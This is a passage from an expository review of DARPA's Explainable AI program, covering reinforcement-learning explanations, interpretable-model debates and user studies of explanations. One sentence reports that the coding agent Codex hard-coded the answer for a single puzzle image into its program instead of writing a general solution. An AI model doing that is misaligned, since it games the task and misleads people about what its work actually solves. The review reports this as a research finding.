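The researchers saw this kind of error in a small grid world. The HRA agent stood directly below the treasure and pushed against a wall until the game ended, because it predicted that it could still collect some gold as well. The separate predictions revealed the mistake, which the total would have hidden. Their own method moves every predictor towards

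r_c + γQ_c(s′, a⁺)

where r_c is the reward of type c that the agent has just received, γ is the discount on later rewards, s′ is the next state, and a⁺ is the action with the highest total value there. All the predictors therefore assume the same next action. Juozapaitis and colleagues proved that this gives the correct value for each type if the agent stores its predictions in a table and keeps trying every action. With neural networks there is no such guarantee, but the predictions came very close to the true values in the grid world.

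These explanations are faithful in a way the heat maps are not, because the agent chooses its action by adding up the same numbers the user sees. But they don't explain why the agent expects 6 more points of treasure, and that expectation can be wrong. The team's retrospective, *From “No Clear Winner” to an Effective XAI Process* (Dodge, Anderson and colleagues), describes showing people the bars alongside saliency maps in a strategy game.

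### Predicting more than reward

Reward decomposition can't help much if a game gives a single point for winning and nothing else. In *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, Lin, Lam and Fern (2020) let the designer choose other quantities for the agent to predict. For a lunar lander, these included how its tilt and speed would change, how much it would use each engine, and whether it would land safely.

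An agent could make such predictions without using them, and then they would say nothing about its choices. Lin and his colleagues prevented this by calculating the value of an action from the predictions alone:

Q(s, a) = C(F₁(s, a), …, Fₙ(s, a))

Each F predicts the future total of one feature, and C is a neural network that turns these totals into an expected reward. The researchers call the predictions embedded self-predictions because they describe what will happen under the agent's own policy. This makes training circular, since the policy and the predictions depend on each other. The program therefore adjusts C to predict the reward while treating the predictions as fixed, and separately adjusts the predictions to match what the current policy would bring about. For agents that store their values in tables, the researchers proved that this method settles on the best policy if the features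 are informative enough.

Dividing credit among features is harder than dividing it among rewards because C may not be a simple sum. The method uses an existing technique called integrated gradients, which moves in small steps from the predictions for the rejected action to those for the chosen one and averages how sensitive C is to each feature along the way. A feature's contribution is this average multiplied by the change in that feature's prediction between the two actions.

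Suppose an action's value is the number of surviving soldiers multiplied by the health of each. The chosen action is expected to leave three soldiers with 4 points of health each, worth 12, and the rejected action one soldier with 2 points, worth 2. Along the straight line between these outcomes, the average sensitivity to the number of soldiers is 3 (the average health), and the average sensitivity to health is 2 (the average number of soldiers). Both features differ by 2 between the outcomes, so the number of soldiers contributes 3 × 2 = 6 and health contributes 2 × 2 = 4, which add up to the full difference of 10. If there are many features, one can then pick out a minimal sufficient explanation as before.

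Lin and colleagues call an explanation sound if the contributions account for the whole difference in value, but more than one division can meet this standard. Changing the number of soldiers first and their health second would give 4 and 6, while the opposite order would give 8 and 2. The straight line is a reasonable compromise, but users should not give much weight to small differences between contributions.

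The method also depends on people choosing good features. The researchers acknowledge that this is controversial in deep learning, where networks usually learn their own features. They argue that suitable features often already exist and that clear explanations can justify the work of choosing them. They tested the method on Lunar Lander, CartPole and a strategy game, and report that the explanations confirmed some of the agents' reasons and exposed flaws in others.

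### Changing the game to find causes

The Charles River team wanted explanations of the form "the agent went west to avoid the enemy, and would have kept going if the enemy had not been there". These are claims about cause and effect, so the team planned to establish them by experiment, changing one thing in the game, keeping everything else the same, and recording what the agent did.

Watching the agent is not enough to tell whether an enemy makes it turn. If enemies tend to appear near corners, the agent will often turn when an enemy is close even if it would have turned at the corner anyway. Suppose instead that the agent turns in 80 of 100 positions with an enemy ahead, but in only 20 of the same 100 when the enemy is removed. The enemy's presence then raised the chance of turning by 60 percentage points.

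The team fitted a causal model of the agent to the results of many such experiments. The model's inputs are things a user would recognise, such as the position of an enemy, and its outputs are the agent's actions. These inputs matter because the network itself receives only pixels. Druce and colleagues point out that a person who asks why a vision system missed a pedestrian might want to know that brighter clothing would have helped, which they couldn't learn from a statement about single pixels.

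Even with an accurate causal model, a program must choose what to tell the user, because many different changes could have altered the same decision. Druce and colleagues illustrate this with an example from philosophy in which some flowers die. The flowers would have lived if the gardener had watered them, or if the Queen of England had, but people mention only the gardener. The team found no general way for a program to make that judgement and left the ranking of explanations as an open problem.

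### Agents without general reasons

The team spent a week playing and rating 1980s video games, then chose Amidar for its first experiments. It trained an agent with DQN, a standard method that learns Q-values. The agent regularly completed most or all of the first level and seemed to play cleverly, sometimes heading towards an enemy and turning down a side passage at the last moment.

But the explanation system did not produce sensible explanations. The agent's reactions to the altered situations followed no consistent pattern. After much debugging, the researchers began to suspect the agent instead of the explanation system. They removed some or all of the enemies, marked parts of the board as already visited, and moved the player to other places. The agent's score collapsed every time, even though some of these changes made the game easier and none should have troubled a player who understood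 it.

The agent had memorised good moves for the situations it usually met, but it had no general rule, such as avoiding enemies, that carried over to others. Druce and colleagues compare it to an actor who storms out of a room because it's in the script, with no idea what the character would do in a different scene. They conclude that its actions were "fundamentally unexplainable". That goes slightly too far. An explanation couldn't give a general reason for a move, but "it learned this move for this exact situation" is true, and useful to an operator deciding whether to rely on the agent somewhere new.

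This agrees with what Oregon State found by examining the internals of networks. In a deterministic game, an agent can score highly by repeating a routine, so a high score alone doesn't show whether it has learned anything more.

The Charles River team then tested whether other training methods gave more general policies. It compared DQN, which chooses actions by their Q-values, with PPO, which adjusts the policy directly, and MuZero, which learns to predict how the game will develop and plans ahead. In CoinRun, the team trained agents on 10,000 levels and tested them on new ones. In CartPole, it tested agents with the pole starting in positions that varied far more than those in training.

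| Test | DQN | PPO | MuZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| New CoinRun levels handled successfully | 80% | 90% | Too expensive to run |
| CartPole trials with the pole balanced for all 500 steps | 82% | 92% | Between the other two |

MuZero was the best of the three at keeping the pole up for 50 steps or fewer. The researchers had limited its planning to 50 steps because longer predictions took too much computation, so its advantage lasted about as far as it could plan. They suggest it was probably also easier to explain within that range, but did not test this. Every method did worse when the environment differed from the one used in training. The percentages come from two fairly simple games, so they are only a rough guide to how the methods compare elsewhere.

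Training on varied levels helps because memorising each one becomes impractical. It also makes the agent a better subject for explanation, since a policy that works in new situations has to respond to features those situations share. The team later applied its causal models to a StarCraft II agent in a system called CAMEL and tested the resulting explanations on players. An explanation might be that the agent attacked a location because of the number of enemies in one half of the map and the health of its own soldiers.

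### Explainable reinforcement learning after the program

The clearest reuse of these methods came from researchers who wanted to verify agents mathematically. *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (2020) adapted the autoencoder method of Koul and colleagues to extract a finite-state controller from a recurrent network. A controller with a limited number of states is much easier to check against a formal requirement, such as never entering a dangerous area, than a network with continuous memory. This makes the controller useful whether or not a person can read it. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes the same adaptation.

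Research on saliency maps for agents also continued. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) compared methods that, like Oregon State's, alter parts of the screen, and it cites both the original blurring paper and the criticism by Atrey and her colleagues. Researchers outside the team also used reward decomposition. One later group built on it to develop agents that learn which parts of a state are responsible for an action and its expected reward.

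Surveys of the field cite the program's papers. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) has a category for methods that convert recurrent networks into simpler forms, and two of the three examples in it are the Oregon State papers on state machines. A separate survey with the same main title, from July 2025, cites the paper on embedded self-predictions.

Researchers have also recently asked whether a game-playing network plans ahead internally. Oregon State had avoided this question in its later StarCraft II work by building an agent that explicitly searched through possible futures, with a design similar to AlphaZero's, the program that mastered Go and chess. Dodge and colleagues argue that the full search tree completely explains such an agent's decision, although it is far too large for a person to read. Neural networks still made the predictions in the tree, so it shows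 which futures the agent compared but not how the networks predicted them.

A network that plays without an explicit search has no search tree to display, so researchers have to look for signs of planning in its activations. In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues studied the network of the chess program Leela Chess Zero. They found that disturbing its activations at the square of a move it would make later could strongly affect its choice of the current move. In 2025, Thomas Bush and colleagues studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. They identified activations that represented the agent's planned routes, and could make it take different routes by changing those activations. Both groups tested their interpretations by intervening, as Atrey and her colleagues had urged, though there is no documentation that they got the idea from her work.

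## Did models built to be readable last?

DARPA assumed that more accurate models were harder to explain. Its call for proposals included a chart of accuracy against explainability, with deep learning at the accurate end and decision trees at the explainable end. Several teams tried to avoid this trade-off by building models that a person could follow from the start.

### Was the trade-off real?

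Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, had helped develop the Bayesian rule lists that DARPA gave as an example of a readable model. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she objected that the chart was not based on data and that its axes had no units. She also doubted that anyone could fairly compare a decision-tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep network from 2018.

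DARPA's slides for bidders labelled the chart "notional" rather than presenting it as a measurement, and Gunning and Aha used the same word. But Gunning and Aha also wrote that there seemed to be an inherent tension between performance and explainability, the claim Rudin disputed.

Rudin's evidence came mostly from tables of data with meaningful columns, such as age or number of arrests. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the accuracy of different algorithms on a fixed data set varied by at most 1%. Being able to read the models helped her group far more than changing algorithms did, because it exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data arose. COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again, needs more than 130 inputs. She reported that three rules based on age and past crimes were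 just as accurate.

Rudin accepted that deep learning had brought major gains in computer vision, though she thought some kinds of readability could be built into image models without making them perform worse. She also acknowledged that some high-stakes task might require a black box, but she had not yet come across such a task.

In a survey, Barredo Arrieta and colleagues (2019) defended a weaker version of the trade-off, arguing that it appears when better performance requires a more complex model. This is plausible for photographs, since nobody has a short list of rules for recognizing a cat from millions of pixel values.

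Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, worked out when each side would be right. They treated readability as a restriction on the models that a training program may choose from. If H is the full set of models and H_I is the readable subset, the error of the chosen model has two parts:

error = (lowest error possible within the set) + (extra error from choosing with limited data)

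The first part can't be lower for H_I, because every model in H_I is also in H. But the second part is often smaller for H_I, because a smaller set offers fewer ways to fit accidents in the training data. Suppose the best model in H has an error of 5% and the best readable model, in H_I, has an error of 8%. With little data, choosing badly might add 7 points for H and 2 for H_I, so the readable model has the lower total error, 10% against 12%. With plenty of data, the additions might shrink to 1 point and 0.5, and the readable model has the higher total error, 8.5% against 6%. Dziugaite and colleagues also showed that finding a simple model can take much more computation than finding a complicated one.

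Later measurements fit this account. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes two studies. One compared methods on 16 biopharmaceutical tasks and found that the best black-box method was less than 5% more accurate on average than the main readable one. The other examined public policy problems and found no direct trade-off between accuracy and readability. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), Billa, Orlandi and colleagues tested 16 readable methods on 216 tables of real data and found that those that explicitly searched for small models took significantly longer to train.

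Some users would accept a gap of that size. Participants in *HIVE* (2021), a set of studies of image classifiers, said how much more accurate a model without explanations would have to be for them to prefer it to one with explanations. The average was 6.2% for low-risk uses and 10.9% for high-risk ones. These were stated preferences, and people might choose differently if a wrong answer had consequences for them.

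### A program for each question

Berkeley's neural module networks answer a question about a picture in steps that a person can inspect. Each module is a small neural network with one job. For "How many objects are right of the blue object?", the system can assemble this program:

1. Find["blue"] produces an attention map that marks the blue object.
2. Transform["right"] turns this into a map of the objects to its right.
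3. Answer["how many"] uses the second map to give a number.

Other modules combine maps. The And module takes the lower of the two maps' values at each position, so a position that scores 0.9 for "red" and 0.2 for "sphere" gets 0.2.

Jacob Andreas and others at Berkeley had published the idea before the program began. *Learning to Reason*, a version of it from April 2017, acknowledges DARPA without naming a program. *Explainable Neural Computation via Stack Neural Module Networks* (Hu, Andreas and colleagues, 2018) acknowledges funding from XAI and another DARPA program.

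The earlier systems made an all-or-nothing choice of module at each step, which made training difficult, and they needed examples of programs that experts had specified. Hu and colleagues instead ran every module at every step and averaged the results, using weights w that add up to 1:

result = Σₘ wₘ × (output of module m)

A small change in the weights now causes a small change in the answer, so ordinary training can improve the choice of modules. The system keeps its maps in a stack, and each module takes the latest map from the top and adds its own. By the end of training, one module typically had over 98% of the weight at each step, so a person could read the steps as a normal program.

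The researchers compared their system with MAC, a network that also works in steps but has no separate modules. They used CLEVR, a set of questions about computer-drawn shapes. People rated how clear the steps were, then guessed, without seeing the system's answer, whether it was correct. Half the answers were correct, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| System | Accuracy on CLEVR | Clarity (out of 4) | People's accuracy in guessing whether it was right |
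|---|---|---|---|
| Modules, trained with expert programs | 96.5% | 3.47 | 54.5% |
| Modules, trained without them | 93.0% | 3.33 | 62.5% |
| MAC | 98.9% | 2.46 | 56.5% |

The guessing scores have a margin of error of about 7 points, so only the middle one is clearly above chance, and it isn't clearly better than MAC's. People were worst at predicting the system they found clearest. Hu and colleagues suspected that this system had learned to imitate the experts' programs without using them as intended to reach its answers. A readable program can therefore be unfaithful too, especially as each module is itself a network whose workings nobody can read.

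Hu and colleagues thought the accuracy figures fit the idea of a trade-off between readability and accuracy. But their comparison includes another modular system, TbD, which scored 99.1%, slightly above MAC. TbD needed expert programs for training, so in this case the drawback of readability was human labour more than lost accuracy.

### Language models write the programs

By 2023, language models could write such programs without being trained for the task. *Modular Visual Question Answering via Code Generation* (Subramanian, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2023) explains that the older design was awkward because its modules had to be trained together on a large data set, replacing one meant retraining, and adding one meant changing the component that reads the question. The paper's system, CodeVQA, gives a language model the question and a list of available functions, and the model writes a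 short Python program. To compare the colours of two trains in different photographs, the program finds each photograph, queries it for the train's colour and checks whether the two answers match. One of CodeVQA's functions uses Grad-CAM to locate objects.

Trevor Darrell of the Berkeley team co-wrote both this paper and the 2018 one, so the work continued after the XAI program, with money from other DARPA programs. On COVR, which asks questions about sets of photographs, CodeVQA scored 50.7%, compared with 45.8% for a similar system that didn't write programs and 57.9% for a model trained specifically for the task. The researchers also examined 100 of CodeVQA's errors. The program was at fault in 14, while 31 involved irrelevant captions and 25 involved mistakes in answering a simpler question, so most of the errors came from parts of the system that a user can't read.

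Surís, Menon and Vondrick (2023), in *ViperGPT*, built a similar system at Columbia University and reported state-of-the-art results. Khandelwal, Pavlick and Sun (2023), in *Analyzing Modular Approaches for Visual Question Decomposition*, examined how much of this came from the programs. One of ViperGPT's functions ran BLIP-2, a large model that can answer questions about images by itself. ViperGPT outperformed BLIP-2 by an average of 8.7% when its designers picked a suitable set of functions for each task, but did 0.8% worse than BLIP-2 when Khandelwal and colleagues supplied the same full set every time. Breaking questions into follow-up questions in plain English kept 92% of the performance of a comparable version of ViperGPT on open questions and did better on multiple choice. The programs made the steps visible, but they were not the main reason for the high scores.

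### And-or graphs and a model of the user

UCLA's team used and-or graphs, which describe a thing by its parts and their possible variations. An "and" node lists parts that belong together, such as the torso and arms of an upper body. An "or" node lists alternatives, such as a bent or a straight arm. To interpret a photograph, the system picks one option at each "or" node. These choices produce a parse graph, a diagram of its interpretation. The system can detect a part directly, infer a whole from its parts, or infer a part from the whole, such as the position of the right leg from the outline of the lower body.

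*X-ToM* (Akula, Liu and colleagues, 2019) added a dialogue that takes account of what the user already knows. ("ToM" stands for theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe.) The user sees a blurred photograph and has to decide, for example, whether the person in it is walking or running. The user can ask where the left arm is, and the system answers by unblurring a circle around it. The system keeps a second parse graph estimating what the user has understood so far, and reinforcement learning trains the system to choose the size, place and sharpness of each circle.

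The user then sees new photographs and predicts what the system will detect in them. Akula and colleagues score these predictions with two measures. Justified positive trust is the share of the system's successes that the user expected, and justified negative trust is the same share for its failures. Suppose the system is right on 80 images and wrong on 20. A user who expects 60 of the successes and 5 of the failures scores 75% and 25%. A user who trusts the system blindly scores 100% and 0%, so the second measure reveals a problem that a simple trust rating would not.

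*CX-ToM* (2021), a follow-up that added counterfactual explanations, describes a test with 120 people. Those who used the dialogue scored significantly higher on both measures than those who saw saliency maps or only the system's answers. But the dialogue differed from the saliency maps in several ways, so it is unclear whether the and-or graph, the model of the user or the chance to ask questions made the difference. Akula and Zhu continued to study trust in their 2022 paper, but that paper was about attention maps.

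### The robot and the medicine bottles

UCLA also used an and-or graph to control a robot. In *A tale of two explanations*, Edmonds, Gao and colleagues (2019) taught the robot to open medicine bottles with safety caps. This is hard to learn by watching, because a camera doesn't measure how hard a hand is pushing. So the researchers recorded 64 demonstrations with a glove that measured force, using three bottles with different locks.

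The robot learned two models from these recordings. The symbolic model was an and-or graph of sequences of actions such as approach, grasp, push, twist and pull. The haptic (touch-based) model was a neural network that converted the forces on the robot's gripper into what a human hand would have felt and predicted the person's next action. A planner combined the two models' predictions. As a simplified example, suppose the robot has just pushed the cap. The haptic model gives "pull" a probability of 0.5, "twist" 0.4 and "push" 0.1, while the symbolic model gives them 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. Multiplying the two probabilities for each action gives 0.05, 0.32 and 0.01, so the robot twists. The robot opened bottles much more reliably with both models than with either alone, and it could also open bottles it had not seen in training.

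In the psychological experiment, people watched the robot with different kinds of explanation and rated how much they trusted it. The symbolic explanation showed the sequence of planned actions, and the haptic one showed the forces on the gripper. A written summary listed the key actions, which in one example were pushing the cap three times and twisting it three times. Detailed displays that followed the robot's decisions in real time raised trust more than the summary did. Participants then watched new attempts without explanations and predicted what the robot would do.

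Edmonds and colleagues concluded that the explanations best suited to building trust did not necessarily come from the parts of the system that contributed most to its performance. One likely reason is that the robot and the viewer need different information. The robot needs the forces to tell whether the lock has released, but a viewer who wants to know what comes next may learn more from a list of steps. Designers who choose an explanation because it inspires trust could therefore leave out the information that decides whether the robot succeeds. XAITK's *Explaining Robot Behaviour* offers the system's code as one of the program's toolkit contributions.

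### Models that give exact probabilities

UT Dallas's team worked with tractable probabilistic models, which can compute probabilities exactly and quickly. One type, the cutset network, begins like a decision tree with a probability on each branch. Each branch ends in a small model of the remaining variables, in which no variable depends directly on more than one other.

The team tested its system on cooking videos, so imagine a network that splits on whether someone is chopping, with a probability of 0.4 for yes and 0.6 for no. The small models at the ends of the two branches are:

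| Probability of | If chopping | If not chopping |
|---|---|---|
| A knife | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| A board, if there is a knife | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| A board, if there is no knife | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Suppose the system sees a board but can't tell whether there is a knife. It adds up both possibilities in each branch:

- Chopping and a board: 0.4 × (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.308
- Not chopping and a board: 0.6 × (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.108

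The probability of chopping is 0.308 / (0.308 + 0.108), or about 0.74. If the system also sees a knife, the same calculation gives 0.288 / (0.288 + 0.06), or about 0.83, so the user can see exactly how much the knife raised the probability.

With 30 uncertain objects, listing every combination would mean adding up about a billion terms. A cutset network avoids this by working through each small model one variable at a time, so the amount of work depends on the size of the network. Even if it gave quick answers, a network with thousands of branches would be too large for a person to read. The Dallas team also combined its models with neural networks. If a neural network detects a knife that isn't there, the calculation shows exactly how that error led to the system's wrong conclusion, but not why the neural network made it.

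### Readable copies of a learned system

PARC and Texas A&M each kept a deep network and added a simpler model for people to read. PARC's system, COGLE (common ground learning and explanation), had three layers. In the bottom layer, neural networks learned to fly a simulated drone. The middle layer used ACT-R, a long-established computer model of human thinking, to connect what the networks had learned with concepts people use. It organised knowledge of the task into levels, from long-range actions down to local ones. The top layer showed the flight on a map, in segments that the system could explain, and let users predict how the drone would do on other missions.

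Texas A&M used mimic learning, in which a shallow model learns to reproduce a deep one's outputs. If a deep network gives a news article a 90% probability of being false, the shallow model trains on that 90% instead of the label "false". A person can then read the shallow model to see which words or topics raise the probability. The team applied its system to sources including news sites, Twitter and Facebook.

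Rudin's objection to post hoc explanations applies to both designs. If a copy agrees with the original 90% of the time, its explanation is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and if it always agrees, there is no need for the original. A copy can also match the original's output for different reasons. Rudin's example is a program that predicts arrests from age and criminal record. Because both are correlated with race, a copy could reproduce most of the program's predictions using race, and a judge who relied on the copy would wrongly conclude that the original uses race too.

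It is unclear whether anyone adopted COGLE after 2021. Training a small model on a large one's outputs, called distillation, is now common, but researchers did this before the program and mostly do it to make models cheaper. The small model is usually another neural network and no easier to read.

### Did large pretrained models make them obsolete?

Hand-designed structure may have declined because large models, trained in advance on huge amounts of data, worked better. This explanation fits visual question answering fairly well. Language models took over assembling programs, and general vision models replaced Berkeley's specially trained modules. *Multimodal Thinking with Renderable Programs* (2026) notes that even the fixed list of functions in systems like ViperGPT became a limitation, and that newer systems write their own tools for each question.

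But the programs themselves survived. *VisualCoding* (2026) improves a single program over many labelled examples of a task, then freezes it and uses it to answer new questions. A person could check such a program once instead of reading a new one for every image. In *Solve Vision with Code* (2026), Luo, Yu and colleagues gave coding agents visual puzzles to solve by writing programs that draw the answer as a video. The agents did better overall than the best model that generates video directly.

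Luo and colleagues also describe readable code that explained very little. On one puzzle, the agent Claude Code worked out a reusable method, while another agent, Codex, identified the answer for that particular image and wrote it directly into the program without the reasoning behind it. *CodeV* (2025) addresses a related problem by training agents so that the outputs of their visual tools are faithful.

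Others want to get rid of the programs. *ATLAS* (2026) argues that running external code is slow, often takes a lot of code for a simple operation, and usually prevents researchers from training the whole system together. Hu and colleagues solved the training problem in 2018 by averaging the modules' outputs, but that solution doesn't work for ordinary Python code.

It was never clear that large models had an advantage on data in tables. Neural networks for this kind of data are also becoming easier to read. *XNNTab* (2025) uses a sparse autoencoder to make a network's features interpretable. It was more accurate than older readable models on nearly every data set tested, matched the black-box models on two, and came slightly below the best of them on another.

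Tractable models have been used alongside language models. In 2025, Guy Van den Broeck of UCLA, one of the universities on the Dallas team, and two colleagues fitted a tractable model to a language model's output. They used it to calculate how likely a half-written sentence was to end up toxic, so that the language model could choose a different next word. A language model can't easily calculate this by itself, because it would have to consider every possible ending. DARPA has also returned to combining machine learning with logical reasoning in its 2026 CLARA program.

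## Did explanations help the people who used them?

A person may understand an explanation and still not use the system any better. DARPA wanted evidence that explanations improved people's decisions, so the teams had to test their systems on users. The program's psychology team, led by the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) in Florida, advised the other teams on what to measure.

### What to measure

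Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, proposed a chain of cause and effect. A user begins with a rough mental model, which is a set of beliefs about how the system works and when it will fail. Explanations revise it. If they are good and the user finds them satisfying, the mental model should become more accurate, and a more accurate mental model should lead to better performance and appropriate trust. This was a hypothesis, and any link in the chain could fail, so the team wanted researchers to measure every stage:

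| Measure | What it should show | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Goodness | Whether the explanation is clear, precise and so on | Independent researchers fill in a checklist |
| Satisfaction | Whether users feel that they understand the system | Users fill in a questionnaire after working with it |
| Mental model | Whether users do understand it | Users predict its behaviour in new situations or describe how it works |
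| Performance | Whether the person and the system do the task better together | Researchers score the results |
| Appropriate trust | Whether users know when to rely on the system | Researchers compare users' reliance with the system's successes and failures |

The goodness checklist and the satisfaction questionnaire cover similar qualities, but different people complete them. An outside researcher might find an explanation of a car's cruise control clear and precise, while a driver who wants to know when it will fail learns nothing from it. Hoffman and his colleagues argued that whether a statement counts as an explanation depends on what the user already knows and what they want to do. They listed ten questions that might lead someone to want an explanation, including how to use the system, what it will do next and what it would have done if something had been different.

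Performance and appropriate trust need separate measures because performance can stay the same while trust becomes less appropriate. Suppose an AI is right in 80 cases out of 100. Without explanations, a user accepts 70 of its right answers and 10 of its wrong ones. With explanations, the user accepts 75 right answers and 15 wrong ones. If the user is always wrong after rejecting a right answer and always right after rejecting a wrong one, they get 80 cases right both times. But with explanations, they accept three-quarters of the AI's errors instead of half.

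The IHMC team also wrote DARPA a review of earlier research, *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019). It warned that experiments tacitly require participants to explain the system to themselves. Someone who has to predict an AI's answers 50 times will form theories about it whether or not the screen shows an explanation, which is one reason to include a group that gets no explanations. Drawing on research about conversation, the review also pointed out that explaining something to people who already understand it can make them doubt their understanding.

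DARPA had asked the team for a computational model, but this proved too ambitious, and the team produced descriptive models instead. So nobody in the program could calculate in advance whether an explanation would help, and each team had to run experiments.

### Was the satisfaction scale any good?

The nine statements in the draft satisfaction scale included that the explanation has enough detail, seems complete, is useful for the user's goals, and lets the user judge when to trust the system. The IHMC team asked 35 people at a DARPA meeting of XAI researchers whether each statement was essential, useful or unnecessary for measuring satisfaction.

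The team converted the answers to a score from −1 to +1, where 0 means that half the respondents accepted a statement as essential or useful, and 0.6 means that 80% did. The average was 0.60 among computer scientists but 0.43 among people with doctorates, which is below the recommended minimum of 0.50. Hoffman and colleagues still considered the agreement reasonably high. Many respondents found a statement about irrelevant details confusing, so the team recalculated the results without it.

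The team then tested whether good explanations scored higher on the scale than bad ones. Eight students and junior researchers at IHMC rated explanations of familiar technology, such as how phones find directions. The good versions averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30.00. The difference was large but, with only eight raters, not statistically significant by the usual standard. The test was also easy, because the bad versions were sparse and contained irrelevant details and false statements. Users are more likely to be misled by an explanation that is accurate and well written but tells them nothing useful.

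### How the teams ran their experiments

The Naval Research Laboratory, with IHMC's help, prepared a template for the Phase 1 experiments that compared full explanations, partial explanations, no explanations and a conventional system. Gunning and Aha describe the partial condition as a way to assess particular features of an explanation. For example, if an interface shows a heat map and a sentence, researchers can remove the sentence and see whether people do worse. Without this condition, an experiment can show that the full explanation helps, but not which part people need.

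Turek reported that about 12,700 people took part in the program's user studies. Researchers guided about 1,900 of them, in person or by video call. The other 10,800, or 85%, did the experiments on their own, for example on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Large groups make it possible to detect small effects, but unsupervised crowd workers usually have less at stake than intelligence analysts or drone operators, and much less experience with the task.

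The teams also tested systems they had built themselves. In the program's last year, the Naval Research Laboratory scored the design of each study, including its task, participants, hypothesis and analysis. This scoring helped guard against careless experiments, but a team could still choose a task that suited its explanations. Because the teams used different tasks and participants, the 12,700 people they tested can't be treated as one large experiment on whether explanations work.

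### What DARPA concluded

In his July 2021 slides, Turek listed several lessons:

- Users preferred systems that explained their decisions to systems that only gave decisions.
- Explanations could improve performance only if the task was hard enough for people to need the help.
- Explanations were more helpful when the AI was wrong, and were particularly valuable in unusual cases.
- The mental effort of interpreting explanations could make people do worse.
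- Measurements could change over time.

These lessons are plausible, but the slide gives no figures for them. It cites only a May 2019 report on the Phase 1 evaluations, so it is unclear how far the later evaluations supported each lesson. A preference for explanations doesn't show that people make better decisions with them.

It makes sense that explanations help most when the AI is wrong, because a user who would accept a right answer anyway gains nothing from an explanation. But users don't know in advance which answers are wrong, and explanations can also make them doubt right ones, as they did in the Rutgers experiment on Bayesian teaching.

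### Birds and a page of advice

The BBN team found that fixed explanations, such as heat maps and lists of features, had limited but mostly positive effects. Ferguson and colleagues describe an experiment that taught people to tell similar bird species apart. When participants chose the wrong species during training, one group saw the team's counterfactual explanations, with the swapped regions outlined in both photographs. Another group saw Grad-CAM heat maps, and a third got no explanation. They then had to identify new birds from memory:

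| Feedback during training | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Counterfactual explanations | 78.77% |
| Grad-CAM heat maps | 74.29% |
| No explanation | 71.09% |

The counterfactual explanations improved participants' accuracy by nearly 8 percentage points over no explanation, and the heat maps improved it by about 3. The retrospective gives only the averages, without the number of participants or a margin of error. The test measured what people had learned about birds, not whether they understood the classifier or knew when to trust it.

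Another of the team's experiments did measure whether people could predict when a system would succeed. At the suggestion of Gary Klein from the psychology team, the BBN researchers examined the results of a visual question answering system and wrote a short summary of its strengths and weaknesses. They told participants that the system was almost always right if the answer was a sport, an animal or a location, and almost always wrong if it had to read letters or numbers. They added that it could usually count to two but not much further. In other cases, they advised participants to use their own judgement, bearing in mind that the system was right slightly more often than wrong.

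Crowd workers then saw pictures with questions and guessed whether the system would answer correctly. About 200 had the summary on every screen, and about 200 others never saw it. Their guesses were correct 61.4% of the time without the summary and 63.9% with it. The difference was statistically significant but amounts to one more correct guess in every 40.

The researchers wrote the summary by hand after studying the system, so an automatic explanation might have done worse. Both groups also learned after each guess whether it was right, which would have helped people without the summary work out some of the rules themselves. Even so, the benefit was modest, given that people could see the summary throughout.

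### No clear winner at Oregon State

Oregon State's team compared two kinds of explanation for an agent in a simple strategy game. The agent controlled a tank in the middle of the map and chose which of four areas to attack. Dodge and colleagues report that 124 people predicted each of the agent's 14 decisions before seeing it. One group then saw a saliency map, another saw bars showing the rewards the agent expected from each action, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. At the end of the two-hour session, all participants wrote descriptions of how they thought the agent worked, which the researchers scored.

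Only the group with both explanations described the agent significantly better than the group with neither. The reward bars helped people predict the agent's next move more than the saliency map did. But every group's success varied greatly from one decision to the next, and the researchers found no evidence that any group improved with practice. The best explanation to provide therefore depended on both the measure and the situation in the game.

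The researchers wondered whether people struggled to form a coherent picture of the agent because the agent had no coherent model of its game. They built a StarCraft II agent that searched a tree of possible futures, then compared explanations with and without the tree in a study of 22 students. The 11 students who saw the tree made 48 comments about the agent's reasoning that drew on the explanation, while the other 11 made 20. Ten of the students with the tree made at least one such comment, compared with five of those without it. The students used the larger explanation more, but this doesn't show that they made better decisions.

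While running this study, the team noticed that participants had to work out both what the explanations meant and how to study them. It therefore adapted the after-action review, a method the US Army devised in the 1970s for learning from exercises. For each decision they review, users say what they expect the agent to do, watch what it does, explain why it did that, and write down what they have learned.

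In the experiment that tested this method, everyone had the same explanations and looked for flaws in the agent's reasoning, but only some followed the review. Those who did reported an average of 13.2 problems, compared with 6.3 for the others. They also found significantly more of the ten known flaws, and a larger share of their reports were correct, which suggests the review did more than make people write more. This is some of the program's best evidence that explanations can be useful, because finding an agent's flaws is close to what a military test operator would have to do. It also shows that people can gain much more from an explanation if they have a good method for studying it.

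The IHMC team had reached a similar view from its reading of psychology. In slides from October 2019, Hoffman (2019) distinguished explaining, which is interactive, from giving users a statement, and argued that a system should help users find the limits of what it can do. A user who predicts a system's decision before seeing it is more likely to notice such a limit than one who reads the reasons for the decision afterwards.

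### Teaming up in StarCraft

Charles River's main study tested whether explanations helped people work with an agent rather than only understand it. The first attempt had limited success because the game and the agent were too complicated. Druce and colleagues concluded that nobody without a background in AI could learn all of such an agent's behaviour in the hour or so available.

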